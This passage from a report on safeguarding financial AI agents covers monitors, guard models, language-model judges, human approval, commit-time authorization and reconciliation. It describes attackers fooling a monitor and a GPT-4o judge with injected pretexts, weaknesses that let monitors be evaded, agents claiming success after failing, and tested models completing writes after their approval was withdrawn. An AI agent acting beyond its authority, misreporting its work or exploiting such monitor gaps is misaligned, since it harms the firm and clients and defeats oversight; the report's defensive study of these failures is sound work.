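In one failure, an attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to "correct" a figure in an audit record. The first write scored 0.6, and the cheap judge approved it. The sum then crossed the threshold, and GPT-4o approved two more writes because they matched the stated reason, a data entry error, which the attacker had supplied. In another, the attacker requested executives' pay data under the pretext of a budget audit. The sum never reached the threshold, so GPT-4o never examined the request.

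FinHarness did worse than the cheap judge alone on direct injection, where the attacker includes the unwanted instruction openly. It let through six of 24 attacks, compared with two for the judge. The developers set FinHarness's scores by hand and did not test it against an attacker who knew those scores.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the administrator's agents send 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful requests raises nine true alarms and misses one. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 99,990 harmless requests.

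| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 1,000 false alarms a day take 83 hours, or the work of about ten people. Reviewers who find that 99 out of 100 alarms are false will probably start dismissing them quickly, much as Citigroup's trader did in 2022.

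This problem usually doesn't show up in tests because so many of the test cases are attacks. Before the agent had used any tool, FinHarness's message rules flagged 53 of the 107 attacks and 3 of the 107 harmless cases, so about 95% of the flags were right. At the administrator, the same rates would produce about five true alarms and 2,800 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be right.

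Yang and colleagues measured three guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on FinVault. The last column applies their false positive rates to the administrator's requests, as a rough guide:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.10% | 29.91% | about 29,900 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.38% | 43.93% | about 43,900 |
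| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.07% | 12.15% | about 12,100 |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged harmless cases more often than attacks, so it was worse than random guessing at telling them apart. LLaMA Guard 4 flagged three in ten harmless cases, which is too many for a firm to use it to block requests. It may still be the most practical of the three for financial agents, as Yang and colleagues believe.

A test with 107 harmless cases is also far too small to show that a guard model's false positive rate is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a firm would need about 30,000 harmless requests in a row without a false alarm.

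### Fixed rules or a language-model judge?

A rule can have a very low false positive rate if it checks something a program can calculate. Dubey tested a check that recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. It caught 60% of failed runs and flagged none of 63 healthy ones. When it also confirmed that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96% of failed runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor trained to recognise normal behaviour caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. The check only works when the correct total can be calculated from the tool results. It would not have caught the bond valued at $98.5 million, because that total matched what the database returned.

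Other rules perform badly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent after its second schema or tool error. Once the agent could read the tools' schemas, it rarely sent a malformed call, and the monitor as a whole did worse than stopping runs at random. A firm that counts format errors would therefore learn little about valid requests. Another rule in the same monitor rejected answers containing a number that no tool had returned, but it often wrongly counted list numbering and parts of dates. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which formal rules over recorded runs caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

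A language-model judge can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a payment fits the purpose of a task. Dubey's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught every run in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of runs with corrupted data, while the statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-data runs. Overall, the judge detected 54.8% of failures with 5.2% false alarms, much worse than the 90% and 2% Dubey assumed when planning how to use it.

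Judges can also accept an agent's claim of success when the agent has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared how well judges and a lightweight text classifier detect these failures. When each method could flag 10% of all runs, the classifier found 72% of the failures and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking runs.

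Payzun and colleagues list other weaknesses of judges. Small changes in a judge's instructions can change its scores, and it may accept a text because it sounds authoritative, as GPT-4o arguably did with the "data entry error". They recommend keeping the judge's version fixed, using several different models, and sending disagreements to an expert instead of averaging the scores. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends trace grading, which scores individual decisions and tool calls as well as the final answer.

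Many designs use rules to decide when to call a judge. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured what this saves:

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Judge examines only actions that a rule selects | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The second method used 69% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. But the rules never selected some harmful actions, including two browser clicks, because the record did not show what the agent had clicked. The administrator could avoid some of these omissions by sending every payment and price change to the judge and using rules only to choose which reads to send.

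### When an error becomes normal

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can come to treat a persistent error as normal. Suppose an agent begins paying a supplier's monthly bill three times, so its payments rise from about $4,000 to about $12,000. With the earlier MAD of $1,000, the first wrong payment scores 5.4 and raises an alarm. If nobody acts on it, the wrong payments gradually replace the correct ones in the period the monitor uses to calculate its medians. Once they have replaced them all, $12,000 scores 0 and the correct payment of $4,000 scores −5.4, so fixing the agent would raise an alarm.

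The same can happen with payees. If a thief's account gets into the supplier register in January, payments to it will look familiar by June.

The administrator could calculate the baseline from a period that staff have checked, then keep it fixed. It would also have to exclude flagged payments from later baselines until someone has reviewed them. But a fixed baseline goes out of date when the business or the agent changes. Dubey trained a monitor on healthy runs of one small open model and applied it to another model doing the same tasks. The monitor could no longer tell failures from healthy runs and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. It worked again after retraining on the new model. A firm that switches models therefore has to rebuild its baselines, and until it has enough checked runs from the new model, it can rely only on fixed rules.

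### Testing a monitor with seeded faults

When a monitor raises no alarms, nothing may be wrong, or the monitor may be broken. A firm can check whether the monitor works by inserting faults and counting how many it detects. The administrator might add the twelve payments of $49,000, the payment of $58,000 and a payment without a lookup to a test copy of its systems. It should use a copy because any test payment the monitor missed on the live system would send real money.

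*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a stricter version of this test. Wu's monitor checks a live agent system's reports for errors disguised as plausible content. It caught all six faulty outputs from past incidents. Wu then switched off the rule meant to catch each fault, one at a time, and each time the fault got through, which confirmed that the rules had caught the faults. The precaution was reasonable because the same system had once run 67 checks for months that turned out to be empty.

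The monitor also raised no false alarms on four legitimate outputs, but it caught none of four new kinds of fault. Seeded faults that resemble past incidents therefore test whether a monitor still catches what it caught before. To estimate how it handles other faults, the administrator would need some written by people who have not read the rules. Small sets of faults give only rough estimates. If the monitor catches 27 of 30 seeded faults, its true detection rate for such faults could be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

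False alarms are easier to measure because the monitor can run in shadow mode, where it examines live requests and records its alarms but cannot block anything. At 100,000 requests a day, the administrator would learn within a day or two roughly how many alarms its staff would face. Wu's first run in shadow mode revealed a rule that wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text, which would have raised false alarms every day.

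Wu then ran the monitor in shadow mode for 26 days and live for 12, and it raised no alarms in either period. Wu had promised in advance not to count a lack of alarms as success, so the study reports the share of correct alarms as undefined.

The monitor itself had ten silent failures. Its test programs wrote invented failures into the live history for about two months. On its first live day, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the daily score, but the report incorrectly showed that they had affected it. Another fault would have recorded "ok" on any day when the monitor failed to save its report. The administrator should therefore label seeded faults, keep them out of its baselines, and check that each alarm reaches a person.

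Wu's system is outside finance, and none of the detection rates above comes from a monitor at a working financial firm. Payzun and colleagues recommend running shadow tests and replaying past runs with one component changed, but publish no detection or false alarm rates.

Results on deliberately inserted faults may also be too optimistic. Dubey's statistical monitors did well on many of these faults, but on failures that arose naturally, they ranked failed runs no better than chance and caught one of three cases in which the agent had made something up. A simple check for a final step that was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs in which the agent had given up without saying so.

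## What do human approval and reconciliation add?

Some harmful requests break no rules and trigger no monitoring alerts. A person may still stop one by refusing to approve it, and reconciliation may detect it afterwards by comparing the firm's records with an independent record of the same transactions or holdings.

### What should an approver see?

Suppose a manager at the fund administrator has to approve every payment above $25,000. For the Tokyo law firm's bill of 5,800,000 yen, the approval screen could simply repeat the agent's request:

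```json
{ "payee": "GB29NWBK60161331926819", "amount": 5800000,
  "currency": "USD", "value_date": "2026-10-30" }
```

To find the mistake here, the manager would have to know whose account this is and look up the invoice. A better screen does that work:

```text
Payee     Law firm, Tokyo (account matches the supplier register)
Amount    $5,800,000, or 11.6% of the fund's net assets
Invoice   5,800,000 yen, about $38,667    CURRENCY DIFFERS
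Usual     Largest of the last 12 payments: $52,000
Changes   1 payment sent, 1 invoice marked as paid
```

For a price correction, the most important line in the approval request would be the number of rows that will change. For a client query, it would be whose records the agent will read and who will receive them.

A program should fill in these lines from the register, the invoice and the payment history. If the agent writes them, the misreading that produced the wrong request can also produce a reassuring description of it. Attackers could also exploit descriptions written by the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks built around harmless-looking summaries for human reviewers.

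Uninformative approval prompts already cause trouble in software development. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt read `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

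*Same Action, Different Justification* tested model reviewers on pairs of identical tool calls in which only one call was properly authorized. Reviewers that saw only the tool, target and parameters scored near zero on some types of pair. A manager who sees only the raw arguments has no more information than those reviewers did.

### How well do people review an agent's actions?

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused commands during coding work. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

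Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which supported its decision to replace most prompts with that check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found better results with people who don't work in software. Participants spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts used plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved.

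The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked the assistant's seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time. Twelve let it read recent bank transactions. Some approvals were understandable, such as the 30 for a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants still approved the unrequested actions 32% of the time.

Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to ask them each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less certain. The administrator should still expect little from a policy that mostly refers decisions to a manager.

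Reviewing finished work is closer to approving a payment whose automatic checks have passed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the visible checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

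Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These groups were small, but the results suggest that knowledge of payments matters more for an approver than knowledge of agents.

### Fewer prompts, better attention

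Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline in Anthropic's study. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Screen design can encourage this. The Citigroup trader in 2022 could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, and Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the screen's design may have made this a habit among traders.

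OpenAI nevertheless advises developers to have users confirm every operation an agent performs through the Model Context Protocol, including reads. If the administrator's agents send 20,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who get tired to argue that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. It did not test real reviewers, but its argument fits the results above.

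The administrator could require human approval only for payments and deletions that are large, unusual or hard to undo. It could also ask for approval of a whole batch or plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. They may reject many plans over matters of taste, so the difference suggests that users engage more with plans, but not necessarily that they detect problems better. For other actions, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task allows.

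A firm can measure its approvers' attention by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The administrator might add a few wrong payments to the approval queue each week and block them from reaching the bank even if a manager approves them. Planted errors may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

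### Two people and one summary

Under a two-person rule, one person prepares a payment and a different person must release it. If an agent prepares the payment and a manager releases it, only one person has examined it. For large payments, the administrator might therefore require two human approvals.

A second approval is useful only if it can fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if the agent summarizes a doctored invoice as "Auditor's fee, 18,400 euros, details match the invoice", and both reviewers read only that summary, neither has any evidence of the fraud. The second approval then adds almost nothing.

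To check independently, the second person has to open the original invoice and look up the auditor's account in the register, without starting from the agent's conclusion. For new bank details, somebody should call the supplier on a number the administrator already had, because a fraudster may have written the one on the invoice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that the reviewer should not benefit from the approval. An account manager who has promised a client a quick payment would be a poor choice.

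A second model isn't automatically independent either. Payzun and colleagues warn that model judges can share blind spots and agree on a wrong answer. Giving the second model a different source of evidence may help more than changing the model, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) leaves it to future experiments to test which kinds of independence reduce shared failures.

### Tying the approval to the request

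An approval that was sound when a manager gave it can be wrong by the time the agent acts, as when the manager withdrew approval for a fraudulent invoice five minutes before the agent paid it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval problems in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the person who approved it. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after a relevant change, such as running a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it.

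Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change checks the approval in the same indivisible step as the change. For a payment to the auditor, it might check these five things:

| Part | What must be true when the payment goes out |
|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval exists and nobody has withdrawn it |
| Premises | The auditor's register entry is still version 7, which the manager saw |
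| Dependencies | The sanctions check has finished |
| Binding | Payee, amount, currency and date are exactly those approved |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the task |

All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves the payment when the register entry is at version 7. The auditor's account then changes, creating version 8. A second manager approves the payment at version 8 but later withdraws the approval. A program that checks the parts separately finds a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so it pays, although no live approval covers the new account. This mixing of approvals appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the advisories.

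A program called CommitGate collects signed statements about these facts from the services responsible for them. The agent can't write or alter the statements. CommitGate looks for one complete justification, and the service that stores the change rechecks that justification when writing the change. If approvals and records are in separate services, the approval service instead issues a single-use reservation that expires and covers only that exact request.

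To see whether agents would notice lost authority by themselves, Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval or another necessary fact changed. This is how often the models completed the task without authority when no outside check stopped them:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
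|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.)

Without a signal, the agents had no way to discover 22 of the 36 changes, so the design partly explains the results in the first column. The last column is more worrying because it shows that agents won't necessarily check their approval even when they have a way to. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool.

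In a separate test with LangChain's standard approval step, an owner changed a relevant fact while the agent was waiting for approval. LangChain then carried out all 28 writes without authority, because it doesn't recheck the approval or the record before running the tool. With CommitGate and a check in the receiving service, none of the 28 was carried out.

CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. Repeated approvals may be a larger burden. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because their authorization referred to the old version. If each payment approval depended on the exact version of a busy cash account, managers would have to approve the same payments repeatedly. The administrator should tie an approval only to facts that matter, such as the payee's account and whether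 enough cash remains.

Like Agenra, the method can't supply a rule that nobody wrote, and it doesn't protect writes that bypass the check. Santos-Grueiro used synthetic tasks, and 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the study gives no general failure rate.

A bank doesn't know about the administrator's internal approvals, so the administrator has to make this check in its own payment service, immediately before sending the request. Slides from UT Austin describe the order as intent, approval, recheck and receipt. The administrator can use the receipt for reconciliation.

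### Comparing the books with outside records

The simplest reconciliation compares the administrator's ledger with the bank statement. If the agent paid a $40,000 invoice three times but recorded one payment, the statement shows two payments that the ledger lacks. For securities, the administrator compares its record of the fund's holdings with that of the custodian, the bank that keeps them. If the ledger shows 10,000 shares and the custodian's record shows 9,000, somebody may have failed to record a sale.

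Control totals let a reviewer check a batch without matching every line. Suppose the administrator approves 50 payments totalling $1,200,000, and the bank reports 52 payments totalling $1,280,000. The difference points to two extra payments of $40,000 each. But if one payment goes to the wrong account, neither the count nor the total changes. Comparing the sums of the account numbers, which have no other meaning, would usually expose that error, but it would miss two payments whose accounts had been swapped.

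Reconciliation finds errors only after they have happened, so the interval between comparisons matters. Suppose the agents send 20,000 requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and one in 1,000 creates a bad record:

```text
Daily comparison:   20,000 / 1,000         = 20 bad records
Hourly comparison:  (20,000 / 24) / 1,000  = 0.83, or about 1
```

The agents make 20 errors a day either way, but with hourly comparisons each error has at most an hour to spread into prices and client reports before a comparison can catch it. If all the requests arrive within eight working hours, the average rises to 2.5 errors an hour. Comparing every hour doesn't help if the bank sends a new statement only once a day.

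Reconciliation can't catch an error when both records take it from the same source. If the administrator creates its ledger entry from the agent's request, the ledger and the bank statement will both contain the thief's account number. The auditor's own statement of unpaid bills would reveal the misdirected payment, because it doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote. Similarly, if the administrator and the custodian buy prices from the same vendor, their records will match even when the vendor's price is wrong.

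Reconciliation also misses harm that leaves the records correct. It wouldn't find the bond that a faulty query valued at $98.5 million, or an e-mail that disclosed an investor's balance.

### Containment and repair

Suppose a comparison at 15:00 shows that an agent has been storing London share prices in pence as if they were pounds since the morning. The administrator first revokes the agent's credential to stop it from storing more wrong prices. Ending its current session may not be enough. According to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog on software engineering, a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens, can maintain access until somebody revokes it. The blog recommends credentials that expire with the task and can't be renewed. A reservation of the kind Santos-Grueiro describes can also remain in effect until it expires, even after the approval is withdrawn.

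Next, staff stop the jobs that use the prices, such as the evening valuation and any payments to departing investors. They use the log to find which rows the agent changed, which valuations used those rows, and which clients received the results. If the log doesn't connect these steps, staff may have to recalculate everything since the morning.

To correct a ledger, accountants normally add a reversing entry that cancels the wrong one, then post the right one. This keeps a record of the mistake. Reversal works when the wrong entry records something that never happened, but not when it records a payment to the wrong account. The 18,400 euros left the bank, so restoring the cash balance in the ledger would create a second error. The administrator should record a claim for the money and show that the fund still owes the auditor.

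Restoring a backup can repair a damaged database, but it also removes legitimate changes made since the copy. If 20 of the 20,000 records added since last night's copy were bad, restoring that copy would also remove the 19,980 good ones. Correcting only the 20 is better if the log identifies them. Backups have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or one request may destroy them along with the live data, as happened at PocketOS.

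Payments are harder to correct because the recipient has to return the money or a court has to order its return. Citibank went to court to recover about $500 million that it had wired to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020. It won on appeal in September 2022, almost a year after the appeal was heard (Mayer Brown, 2022), and settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). A thief would probably have moved the money long before then.

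Disclosed data can't be recovered in the same way. The administrator can replace an exposed password, ask recipients to delete a file and warn the investors concerned, but it can't tell whether someone kept a copy or make a recipient forget an investor's balance.
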